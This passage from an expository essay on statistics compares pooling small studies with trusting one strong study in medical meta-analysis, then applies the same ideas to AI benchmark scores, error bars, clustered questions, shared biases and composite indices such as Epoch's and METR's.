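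They also compared large trials with each other on the topics from LeLorier and colleagues' article and got a kappa of 0.33, close to the 0.35 that LeLorier and colleagues had found between the pools and the large trials. By that measure, a pool of earlier trials predicted a large trial's result about as well as another large trial would have. Some of the failures that LeLorier and colleagues blamed on meta-analysis would therefore have occurred with any method of prediction.

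The magnesium trials show how much can depend on which large study comes first. LeLorier and colleagues listed magnesium after heart attacks among their examples of very good agreement. The pool passed their test because it agreed with LIMIT-2, a large trial that was also misleading. They had searched for large trials published up to the end of 1994, so they did not have ISIS-4, which appeared a few months later.

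A large study can also go wrong because of its design. In one of the four mental health disagreements, three small trials found no advantage for the antipsychotic olanzapine over older drugs, while a large trial found that it halved treatment failures. But 53 percent of patients on the older drug had left the large trial within six weeks, compared with 34 percent of those on olanzapine, and Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that the older drug's high dose may have been partly responsible. Enrolling more patients at the same doses would have made the estimate more precise, but it would not have made the comparison fairer.

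In psychology the equivalent danger is a protocol that fails to produce the effect. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment on how people learn categories. The original effect was 1.49, but a first replication found 0.17. Two of the researchers then ran four more replications, removing small departures from the original procedure, and the last one found 0.71. If fifty laboratories had copied the first replication, they would have produced a very precise estimate near 0.17. But someone who keeps adjusting an experiment until the effect grows may be selecting a lucky result, so the final procedure would need a fresh test before anyone preferred 0.71.

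## Measuring disagreement from a handful of studies

Whether pooling is better than trusting one strong study depends on how much the true effects vary, which analysts usually estimate from how much the results disagree. This works with dozens of studies, but few medical questions have that many. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, cite a sample of 22,453 medical meta-analyses in which the median number of studies was three and only 1 percent had 28 or more. The random-effects model is therefore least reliable for the small, varied collections where people most want to use it.

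### When the estimate of tau is zero

The DerSimonian-Laird formula sets tau to zero whenever Q is no larger than k − 1, which often happens by chance when there are few studies. Suppose the true tau is 0.175 and every study has a standard error of 0.20. The estimate will be zero 55 percent of the time with two studies, 31 percent with five and 17 percent with ten. When the estimate is zero, the random-effects model becomes the common-effect model, and its confidence interval makes no allowance for differences between settings. Even when the estimate is above zero, the standard interval is calculated as if the estimate were exact.

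In the six-study example, the estimate of tau is 0.175, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0 to about 0.52. The six results are therefore compatible with giving the strong study 56 percent of the weight, if tau is at the bottom of that range, or only 18 percent, if it is at the top.

### The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman interval

Two pairs of statisticians, Hartung and Knapp and Sidik and Jonkman, independently proposed a wider interval. It keeps the random-effects mean and weights but changes the margin of error:

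q = Σwᵢ*(yᵢ − M*)² / (k − 1)

M* ± t × √q × SE(M*)

The factor q compares the actual scatter of the results with the scatter expected under the model, and equals 1 when the two match. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and replaces the usual 1.96. It is 12.7 with two studies, 4.30 with three, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten.

IntHout and colleagues simulated thousands of meta-analyses with a known true average effect and counted how often each method wrongly found an effect. Subtracting those error rates from 100 gives the coverage, which is how often the interval contains the true average and should be 95 percent. The table gives the range of coverage across levels of heterogeneity from low to very high (I squared from 25 to 90 percent).

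| Number of trials | DerSimonian-Laird, equal sizes | Hartung-Knapp, equal sizes | DerSimonian-Laird, one trial ten times larger | Hartung-Knapp, one trial ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75–94% | 94.6–95.3% | 69.1–86.2% | 90.8–93.5% |
| 3 | 82.5–94.1% | 94.4–95.3% | 77.9–86.3% | 89.3–92.9% |
| 5 | 87.3–94.3% | 94.5–95.3% | 85.5–88.4% | 90.1–94.7% |
| 10 | 91.2–94.4% | 94.4–95.2% | 90.0–91.5% | 91.2–94.7% |
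| 20 | 93.4–94.4% | 94.7–95.4% | 92.2–93.1% | 92.8–95.1% |

When trials are equal in size, the Hartung-Knapp interval is almost exactly right, even with only two trials. It does worse when one trial is much larger than the rest, which is the most important case when choosing between pooling and trusting one strong study, but it is still clearly better than the standard interval. The simulated trials had no bias, so these results are optimistic for real studies.

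The choice of interval often changes the conclusion. IntHout and colleagues reanalysed 689 Cochrane meta-analyses from 2012, of which 315 were statistically significant with the DerSimonian-Laird method. A quarter of these were no longer significant with the Hartung-Knapp method. Of the 50 significant meta-analyses that had at most five studies, with one study more than five times as large as the smallest, 27 lost their significance.

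If two studies happen to report exactly the same estimate, q is zero and the new interval has no width, however small the studies are. Agreement that close is mostly luck, so a common fix is to replace q with 1 whenever it is below 1. *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015) recommends this modified version when studies are few and differ in precision. It rarely gives too many false positives, but with only two or three studies the interval can be so wide that it seldom detects an effect.

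One example pools three studies of whether a genetic variant is linked to juvenile arthritis. Three ways of estimating tau all gave zero, but a confidence interval for tau extended to 0.33, which would mean an I squared of 90 percent. The standard and Hartung-Knapp intervals for the association both excluded zero, while the modified interval included it. The researchers could not determine from the three results which interval to believe.

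Röver and colleagues report that other statisticians have called the problem effectively unsolved when there are only two studies. In *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016) tested the available methods on five examples from rare diseases and in simulations. The standard interval missed the true effect too often, while the Hartung-Knapp intervals, with or without the modification, were generally too long to support any conclusion.

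### Adding outside information about tau

Two or three results contain very little information about tau, but other research contains a good deal. A Bayesian analysis can use it by starting from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of tau is before anyone sees the results. The analysis then averages over these values, as Rubin's did for the eight schools. A common choice is the half-normal distribution, which is a bell curve centred on zero with the negative half removed:

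p(τ) ∝ exp(−τ² / 2s²), for τ ≥ 0

The analyst chooses only the scale s. For the logarithms of odds ratios, s is often 0.5, which puts half the probability below a tau of 0.34 and 95 percent below 0.98. With a tau of 1, the odds ratio could easily be seven times the typical value in one place and a seventh of it in another. Few treatments vary that much, so this prior mainly rules out implausibly large values.

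Past meta-analyses can help set the scale. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (Röver, Sturtz and colleagues, 2022) fits one model to 40 meta-analyses, with 131 studies in total, from the German institute that assesses medical treatments. Each meta-analysis has its own tau, and the model estimates the distribution these come from. Simply collecting the published estimates of tau would be a poor method, because each estimate is noisy and many are zero by luck. The estimated scale was 0.22, less than half the conventional 0.5. For a future meta-analysis of the same kind, the model predicts an even chance that tau is below 0.14 and a 5 percent chance that it is above 0.46.

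The distribution of tau differs in other collections. For standardized mean differences, *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) cites a distribution fitted to Cochrane reviews, with a median tau of 0.18, and a set of 189 estimates from a leading psychology journal, with a median of 0.20. The top 5 percent begins at 2.43 in the first and at 0.66 in the second. With few studies, the width of the final interval depends heavily on the large values the prior allows, so the choice of collection matters even though the medians are close.

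The usual objection is that the prior then decides the result. Röver and colleagues concede that this can happen when studies are few. The table below shows how much the prior affects the result in the shared example. It uses two half-normal priors, one with the conventional scale of 0.5 and one with a scale of 0.12, which is the German estimate converted to standardized mean differences. The last column covers a hypothetical case with only two studies, the strong one and the weak one with an estimate of 0.50.

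| Method | All six studies | Two studies only |
|---|---|---|
| DerSimonian-Laird | 0.32 (0.12 to 0.52) | 0.26 (−0.13 to 0.64) |
| Hartung-Knapp | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.56) | 0.26 (−2.23 to 2.74) |
| Modified Hartung-Knapp | 0.32 (0.06 to 0.58) | 0.26 (−2.23 to 2.74) |
| Bayesian, prior scale 0.12 | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.20 (−0.04 to 0.50) |
| Bayesian, prior scale 0.5 | 0.31 (0.08 to 0.59) | 0.26 (−0.40 to 0.98) |

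The choice of prior makes a modest difference with six studies. With only two, the conventional prior gives an interval two and a half times as wide as the German prior does, so the objection is correct.

But the methods without a prior also depend on an assumption about tau, often a worse one. Estimating tau as zero from two studies treats it as certain that effects never vary. At the other extreme, the Hartung-Knapp interval includes an average effect of 2.7 standard deviations, when researchers already call an effect of 2.0 "huge". Readers can at least dispute a stated prior, and an analyst can report the result with a narrow prior and a wide one. If the conclusion changes between the two, the studies have not settled the question.

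A prior based on published meta-analyses also includes variation in those studies' biases. None of the methods in the table corrects a bias that the weak studies share, so with all six studies every interval is still centred near 0.3. If the true effect is 0.10, the wider intervals include it only because they are wide.

### Borrowing only from studies that agree

Sometimes the analyst cares about one study's setting and wants the others only as support. They might, for instance, use larger trials in adults to support a small trial in children. Partial pooling does this by pulling the study's estimate toward the others. But the size of the pull depends on tau, the standard deviation of the true effects across studies, which can't be estimated well from a handful of studies.

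Tau also limits how much there is to borrow. Röver and colleagues give a formula for the most that other studies can contribute, even if there were infinitely many and each were enormous:

maximum extra participants = (σ / τ)²

Here σ is a study's standard error multiplied by the square root of its number of participants, about 2 for a standardized mean difference with two equal groups. With a tau of 0.175, research from other settings, however much there is, adds at most as much information as about 130 extra participants in the setting of interest. That limit rises to nearly 500 with a tau of 0.09, as in close replications in psychology, and falls to 37 with a tau of 0.33. The strong study already has about 625 participants, so other research adds little to it unless effects are very similar across settings. A weak study with 100 participants could more than double its effective size.

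In dynamic borrowing, the data determine how much the outside evidence counts. In one version, the analyst assigns a probability to the outside evidence being relevant and another to its being irrelevant, then updates both using the local results. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the effect in one weak study's setting and considers borrowing from the strong study. If the strong study is relevant, the analyst expects the local effect to be near 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If it is irrelevant, the analyst allows for a much wider range of effects, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each possibility starts with a probability of 50 percent.

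For the weak study that also found 0.10, the probability of relevance rises to 80 percent, and borrowing cuts the standard error from 0.20 to about 0.14. For the weak study that found 0.65, the probability falls to 31 percent and the estimate moves to 0.52. Without the second possibility, the analyst would have pulled that estimate down to 0.30. A study that found 1.10 would borrow almost nothing.

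This protects well against evidence with very large errors but poorly against evidence with moderate ones. A weak study that found 0.40 would raise the probability of relevance to 68 percent, although the gap of 0.30 is as large as the bias suspected in the shared example. Oberst and colleagues had the same difficulty when they used the gap between two sources to decide how to combine them. The starting probability is also a judgment, and one comparison between two studies can correct it only slightly.

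### Whether to pool at all

Cochrane's current handbook allows a meta-analysis of as few as two studies. For two or three studies, Deeks and colleagues advise reviewers to calculate both the standard and the Hartung-Knapp interval and compare them, because the standard interval is probably too narrow and the Hartung-Knapp interval may be too wide. In one of their examples, three trials all clearly favour a treatment, but the Hartung-Knapp interval extends to a large harm. Relying on that interval could lead doctors to dismiss a treatment that works. The review software uses the standard interval by default and suggests the Hartung-Knapp interval when there are at least three studies and the estimate of tau is above zero.

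Brini and Leung would make the Hartung-Knapp method the main analysis, especially when there is heterogeneity. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, also consider it a suitable replacement for the standard method, but would report conventional results alongside it. Hartung-Knapp seems the better choice with four or more studies. With two, neither method's interval is good enough to be the main result, and a Bayesian analysis with a stated prior is more useful.

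Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies and small studies do not have systematically different results from large ones. With fewer studies, the interval can be far too wide or far too narrow. The six-study example has enough studies, but its small studies probably do differ systematically from its large ones. Its prediction interval also depends on the method chosen for the confidence interval, because the software uses the same multiplier for both. Choosing the standard method instead of Hartung-Knapp narrows the prediction interval given earlier to about −0.1 to 0.7.

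The handbook's chapters differ slightly on when not to pool. Deeks and colleagues say that an average may mislead when results vary considerably, particularly if some studies find benefit and others harm, and that a review need not contain a meta-analysis. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, consider variation a weak reason not to pool, because any other way of summarising the same studies faces the same problem. They would consider a prediction interval first. They accept missing data and serious concerns about bias as good reasons. In those cases, they recommend that reviewers list the results in tables and plots, grouped by a characteristic that matters for interpreting them.

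Listing results leaves readers to combine them, often by counting how many were significant. McKenzie and Brennan call this method unacceptable, and warn that reviewers slip into it with phrases like "most studies found". A small study can miss a real effect because it has too few participants, and the count treats that as evidence against the effect. In the six-study example, three of the weak studies are significant and the other three studies are not, so the evidence looks evenly split. Counting the direction of each result instead gives six out of six in favour, with a p-value of 0.03 on a simple sign test. That count is valid if the studies are unbiased, but it gives the strong study the same weight as each weak one.

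A table is a better main result for the six studies than any single average. It should show the strong study and the weak group separately, with notes on how each study recruited and measured people. A reviewer who has to give one number can add the pooled estimate and state the assumption behind it, that the weak studies do not share a large bias.

### Testing for missing studies

Unpublished studies may explain the gap between the weak studies and the strong one. The usual check is a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimate against its precision. Without selective publication, the small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the large ones. Egger's test measures asymmetry in the plot by fitting the same line as PET and testing whether the slope differs from zero.

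In *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots*, Simmonds (2015) tested these checks on simulated meta-analyses of five to 100 studies with varying degrees of publication selection. With ten studies, every method usually missed the selection. Egger's test reached 50 percent power only if selection was extreme or there were many studies, for example more than 50, and real differences between the studies lowered its power further. Judging the plot by eye didn't solve the problem, because with ten studies, chance could readily explain an imbalance among the five smallest unless all five fell on the same side.

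Cochrane's training slides therefore recommend testing only when there are at least ten studies and they are not all of similar size. They add that a non-significant result usually cannot rule out publication bias. A significant result doesn't prove it, since small trials may enrol patients who benefit more.

In the six-study example, Egger's test gives a p-value of about 0.08, which misses the usual threshold even though the weak studies average four times the strong study's estimate. Because all five weak studies have the same standard error, the slope depends only on the gap between their average and the strong study's estimate, so the test only remeasures a difference already visible in the averages.

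## Combining small benchmark results for AI models

Tests of AI models raise the same problems as clinical trials, and many are just as small. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers run a language model on many benchmarks and report the percentage it gets right on each. Each benchmark is a study, its questions are the sample, and the quantity being estimated is an ability that the questions should represent, such as programming skill. To find out which of two models is better at programming, someone can average the scores from ten benchmarks or rely on the best benchmark.

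Many benchmarks are small because good questions are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, cite a contract-reading test that has 510 labelled documents and cost around $2 million to build. Another benchmark, of machine learning skills, has only 75 tasks.

### Two sources of noise

An evaluator can ask a model the same question many times, and the model will have no memory of its earlier attempts. Its answers will often differ, because models choose their words partly at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses such repeated answers to split the chance error in a score into two parts:

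total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might have been easier or harder. Prediction variance comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. With N questions and K answers to each, the standard error of the score is

SE = √((data variance + prediction variance / K) / N)

Suppose a model gets 50 percent on a test of 30 questions. Wang finds that a particular distribution of question difficulty fits real results well. Under that distribution, the variance from the choice of questions and the variance from differences between repeated answers to the same question are both 0.125. With one answer per question, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points. Collecting 80 answers to each question lowers it only to 6.5 points, because repetition doesn't reduce the error from the choice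 of questions.

For someone who cares only about those 30 questions, the data variance doesn't matter, and the standard error after 80 answers is 0.7 points. Wang thinks performance on a fixed set of questions is rarely the right target, except for something like a driving theory test whose questions are public.

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ranked 11 models on small mathematics competitions by estimating each model's chance of success on every question. On two of the competitions, the ranking settled after an average of 44 and 27 attempts per question. Rankings by the usual alternative, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, took about 70 and 49 attempts. A ranking counted as settled when it matched the one after 80 attempts at the same questions, so the order could still change with next year's competition.

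### Comparing two models on the same questions

Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of the data variance. If both models find the same questions hard, an unusually hard test lowers both scores and barely changes the gap between them. Wang illustrates this reduction with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using two models that each solve about half of them.

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
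|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Different questions, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same questions, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same questions, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Wang measured prediction noise and data noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models. Prediction noise was usually larger in paired comparisons, so averaging repeated answers often helps a great deal. For two versions of one model in training, the data standard error was about a sixth of the prediction standard error. Averaging 36 answers would then cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size.

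This is probably because developers train models on similar data with similar methods, so the models do poorly on the same questions. There are exceptions, such as one coding benchmark where data noise was the larger part when Wang set the models to answer less randomly. All the tests scored answers as right or wrong, so the pattern may not hold for essays or conversations.

Average accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure, even when the difference between two models is estimated precisely. In one of Wang's examples, a model solves each problem on one attempt in ten, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second model has the higher average, 50 percent to 10 percent. But someone who can check answers automatically and make many attempts would solve every problem with the first model and only half with the second.

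### When a plain average is worse than one benchmark

Leaderboards often average benchmark scores without regard to size. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 50 percent on two benchmarks, one with 10,000 questions and one with 100. With one answer per question, the standard errors are

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.5 points

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 points

and the standard error of their simple average is

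√(0.5² + 5²) / 2 = 2.5 points

The average is five times less precise than the large benchmark alone. Wang gives the same warning about averaging HumanEval with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with roughly 10,000 questions. Inverse-variance weights would avoid the problem by giving the large benchmark 99 percent of the weight, but then the small one would barely affect the result.

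This arithmetic assumes that both benchmarks measure the same thing. If the target is a broad ability and the model's true accuracy varies between benchmarks, the plain average of the two is the better estimate when tau exceeds about 3.5 points. With a tau of 10 points, the typical error is 7.5 points for the average and 10 for the large benchmark alone.

Real differences between benchmarks are often much larger than 3.5 points. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, answered 84 percent of reasoning questions correctly but only 47 percent of coding questions. So Wang's warning applies to benchmarks that test nearly the same skill, and is a poor reason to let a huge knowledge quiz outweigh a small programming test.

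For comparing two models across several benchmarks, Wang suggests combining z-scores. The z-score for a benchmark is the gap between the models divided by the standard error of that gap:

zᵢ = (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) / SE(Aᵢ − Bᵢ)

combined z = Σwᵢzᵢ / √(Σwᵢ²)

Setting every wᵢ to 1 gives each benchmark equal weight, which Wang recommends as a starting point. Setting each wᵢ to the square root of the number of questions in that benchmark gives each question equal weight. An evaluator can also give more weight to the benchmarks that matter most for the evaluation's purpose.

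Suppose model A leads by 1 point on the large benchmark and 6 points on the small one. By Wang's rule of thumb, a paired gap has about the same standard error as a single model's score, so the z-scores are 2.0 and 1.2. The combined z is 2.26 with equal weights and 2.11 with weights based on the number of questions. Both exceed the usual threshold of 1.96.

A combined z measures how surprising the results would be if the models were equally good, not how much better one of them is. Even when the z-scores are weighted equally, the large benchmark still dominates, because a 2-point lead gives a z of 4 on it and only 0.4 on the small one. If A is far better at coding and B far better at reasoning, the z-scores from the two kinds of benchmark can cancel and make the models look alike. Wang therefore advises checking the separate z-scores for consistency before combining them.

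The formula also assumes that the benchmarks' errors are independent. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both tests used the same flawed marking program, the combined z with equal weights would fall from 2.26 to 1.85 and no longer be significant.

### Error bars for small tests

The usual 95 percent interval for a score relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. Twenty questions may be too few for this approximation to hold. If a model gets all of them right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

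The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids this. With p for the observed accuracy and z equal to 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

| Correct out of 20 | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% |
| 19 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual 95 percent interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely both stayed close to 95 percent throughout. The shortfall at 100 questions is modest, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual method for tests with thousands of questions. Their simulated models' accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and the usual interval is least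 reliable near those extremes. For a model that gets half the questions right, the choice of interval hardly matters, as the table shows.

Many evaluators instead use the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the questions they already have. It did badly on small tests too, and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against it for tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

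### Questions that resemble one another

Even the Wilson interval assumes that the questions are independent. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect of violating this assumption, using a benchmark that turns each school mathematics problem into many variants. A small mathematics model answered repeated draws of 100 problems. The standard deviation of its score across draws was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates.

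The usual intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but they contained the model's score on the full collection 99 percent of the time in the first case and 51 percent in the second. The correlation between variants of one template was about 0.74, so by the formula for correlated studies, 100 such problems count as roughly 13 independent ones.

Other tests have much weaker clustering. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming tasks from 12 software projects, and the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks drawn from two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random. A test built from two projects contains almost no information about how much projects differ, so Qiu estimated this from other models' published results. Ten earlier entries were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new entry to within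 about 3 percent.

Sometimes nobody has recorded which prompts belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) grouped prompts by similar wording and found that the usual methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their corrected intervals were often narrower than the usual ones, although fewer independent prompts should make intervals wider. On one security test, the usual interval for a model's success rate was 22 to 40 percent and the corrected one was 24 to 28 percent. Grouping the prompts by hand gave an estimate of 20 percent, outside the corrected interval. The method treats the groups it finds as the complete set of topics instead of a sample from a larger set, so it leaves out most of the data noise.

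### Partial pooling across tasks

Hierarchical models handle grouped questions and small samples together. HiBayES, a software package that Luettgau and colleagues built at the UK AI Security Institute, applies the partial pooling of the eight schools example to a model's accuracy in each domain:

log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = θⱼ, with θⱼ drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ

Here pⱼ is the accuracy in domain j. Using the log-odds keeps every estimate between 0 and 100 percent.

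For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Luettgau and colleagues had 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers. Counting every answer equally gives an overall accuracy of about 78 percent, which mostly reflects reasoning because most of the answers came from that domain. The HiBayES estimate was roughly 66 percent, midway between the accuracies for the two domains. That estimate is better if coding and reasoning matter equally, but averaging the two domain percentages gives almost the same number. Partial pooling had very little effect because each domain had more than a thousand answers.

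It matters more when answers are scarce, and so does the prior. In this example, the prior gave a 95 percent chance that σ was below about 0.2, but the two domains differed by 1.8 on the log-odds scale. Thousands of answers were enough to override the prior. With only 20 answers per domain, the prior would have pulled the coding and reasoning scores much too close together.

Luettgau and colleagues also propose calling two models equivalent when one's interval lies wholly inside the other's. This makes it easier to call models equivalent when there is little data on one of them, because its interval is wide. A model that gets 10 of 20 questions right has an interval of about 30 to 70 percent, which contains the interval for a model that gets 1,200 of 2,000 right. The rule would call these two models equivalent, even though the first could be far better or far worse than the second.

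*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of questions. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps changed only a quarter as much as the bootstrap estimates. A strong prior would also make the estimates stable, even if they were wrong. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, tested a closely related method on real and simulated benchmarks. According to NIST, the American standards agency that published the work, the method gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods and measured uncertainty more efficiently, but only when its extra assumptions suited the data.

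Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, measured how much partial pooling helps in a case where the model's true accuracy is known. They took the answers Microsoft's phi-4 model gave to 9,324 questions of 34 types, then tried to recover its accuracy on each type from a random tenth of the answers. Estimating each type's accuracy only from its own sampled answers, about 27 per type, gave a typical error of 8.2 points. Pulling the 34 estimates toward their common mean barely reduced that error.

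Most of the improvement came from outside information. Kawano and colleagues knew how many earlier models had answered each question correctly, so they could adjust for a sample that happened to be easy and predict which types phi-4 would find hard. Using that information, and basing each type's estimate more on results for other types in the same benchmark, reduced the typical error to 5.9 points, about as much as nearly doubling the number of answers would have. The answers of a single earlier model helped much less, and one method that relied on them too heavily had larger errors than using no outside information.

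### Errors that benchmarks share

All these methods estimate how a model would score on more questions of the same kind. They can't detect an error that affects every question or every benchmark.

Leaked questions are the best-known example of an error that more questions or repeated answers would not correct. Models learn from internet text, which may include published benchmarks and their answers. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and would otherwise have an accuracy of p, its score is too high by c(1 − p). With a fifth of the questions leaked and a true accuracy of 50 percent, the score is 60 percent. A paired comparison removes the error only if both models have memorised the same questions.

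Weak prompting has the opposite effect. A model may fail a task because the evaluator gave it poor instructions, too little time to reason, or no way to run the code it wrote. Luettgau and colleagues note that scores can change dramatically with the effort put into such things. An evaluator who uses one basic setup for ten benchmarks will underestimate the model on all ten. There is no reason to expect leaks and weak prompting to cancel out, because their effects can differ in size and leaks matter most for old public questions, while tools matter most for long practical tasks.

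Benchmarks may also share a format. A model that is good at eliminating wrong options has an advantage on every multiple-choice test, whatever the subject. Evaluators often use a second language model to judge open-ended answers, and these judges tend to give higher scores to long or confident answers, and sometimes to their own writing. Benchmarks that use the same judge therefore share its biases.

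Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people. Arawjo found that this agreement offers little protection against false positives. With several common measures of agreement, false positives were most frequent when agreement was "almost perfect", likely because a small, consistent bias looks like a precise result when the judge has little random error. Arawjo's remedy is to have people mark a random sample of the answers and subtract the judge's average error from its score. Suppose a judge passes 72 percent of 1,000 answers. People mark a random 50 of them and pass 64 percent, while the judge passes 74 percent of the same 50. The judge's average error is therefore 10 points, and the corrected score is 72 − 10 = 62 percent, with a wider interval because the correction rests on only 50 answers.

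Developers also choose which scores to publish. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected results from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The reports mentioned 416 candidate benchmarks. Even AIME 2025, a popular mathematics test, had scores for 61 of the models, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had scores for 47. Zhu and colleagues, some of whom work at the model developer Alibaba, regard selective reporting as one of the main threats to benchmarks. Their counts can't show how common it is, because a score may also be missing if the benchmark came out after the model or had become too easy to be worth running.

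Even a little selection can bias the combined result. Suppose two models are equally good, and a developer compares them on ten benchmarks where the gap has a standard error of 5 points. If the developer publishes only the five most favourable results, its model will appear to lead by 3.7 points on average, and the combined z will average 1.65, which is close to significance. If the true gap also varies between benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the apparent lead grows to 5.2 points. Larger benchmarks would not remove this second kind of selection, in which the developer chooses the subjects its model is good at.

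An independent evaluator can prevent this, much as registration does for trials. The evaluator fixes the list of benchmarks in advance and runs every model on all of them, though this doesn't help with leaked questions.

### A composite index or one careful suite

Two well-known measures of AI progress use opposite approaches to pooling. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score for each model. METR, an independent evaluator, instead built a suite of mostly software tasks and timed skilled people doing many of them.

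Epoch's index can't simply average the scores, because different models have taken different tests. It estimates an ability C for each model together with a difficulty D and a steepness α for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Because the formula accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, a model that has taken only hard benchmarks isn't penalized for its low scores. The formula also limits the influence of benchmarks that have become too easy. With a steepness of 1, raising a model's ability from 2 to 3 lifts its expected score from 50 to 73 percent on a benchmark of difficulty 2, but only from 95 to 98 percent on one of difficulty −1. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

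It is a strong assumption that each model has a single ability. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cites a comparison of several models in which none did best in every scenario, not even the ones that led the overall ranking. An index can summarize general progress well and still mislead a company that needs a model for one job.

METR measures a model's ability in units of time, which are easy to understand. It fits a curve to the model's success rate against the time each task takes a skilled person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR calculates uncertainty intervals by resampling families of tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the same approach for tests of models that operate computers, because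 resampling only the attempts greatly understates the uncertainty.

The intervals can be very wide. In November 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The suite had few tasks long enough for the model to fail reliably, so the data put only a weak upper limit on the horizon. METR has since added longer tasks, but each is expensive to write and time, and a suite that gives precise estimates for today's models will soon be too easy for their successors.

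The width of METR's interval is not a reason to trust the composite more. Resampling benchmarks can show how much an index depends on the particular tests in it, but it leaves out any error they all share. The formula for comparing a weak pool with a strong study applies here too. Suppose one careful suite has a standard error of 3 points, 20 ordinary benchmarks have standard errors of 5 points each, and a model's true accuracy varies between tests with a tau of 8 points. The 20 benchmarks estimate the model's average ability better than the suite does if their shared bias is below about 8 points. The leak in the earlier example added 10 points, which would make the suite the better estimate.

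The suite is much better for measuring the kind of work it contains. Its typical error is 3 points, while the benchmarks' is more than 8 even with no bias. A company deciding whether to let a model work alone on long programming jobs should therefore give more weight to METR's measure, while someone following general progress over several years should prefer Epoch's. A bias that raises every model's score equally does little harm to a ranking, so the composite is safer for comparing models than for judging whether one has reached a fixed level of ability. Neither measure can show how much a model helps the people who use it, which takes experiments with human participants.

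## Combining trials of whether AI helps people

An uplift trial compares people who have AI help with people who do not. Many of these trials concern biology, because governments and AI developers worry that a chatbot could teach an untrained person to do dangerous laboratory work. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3, now long out of date, outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But answering questions is easier than getting an experiment to work, and only a trial in which people do laboratory work can measure how much AI helps them do it.

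### The Active Site trial

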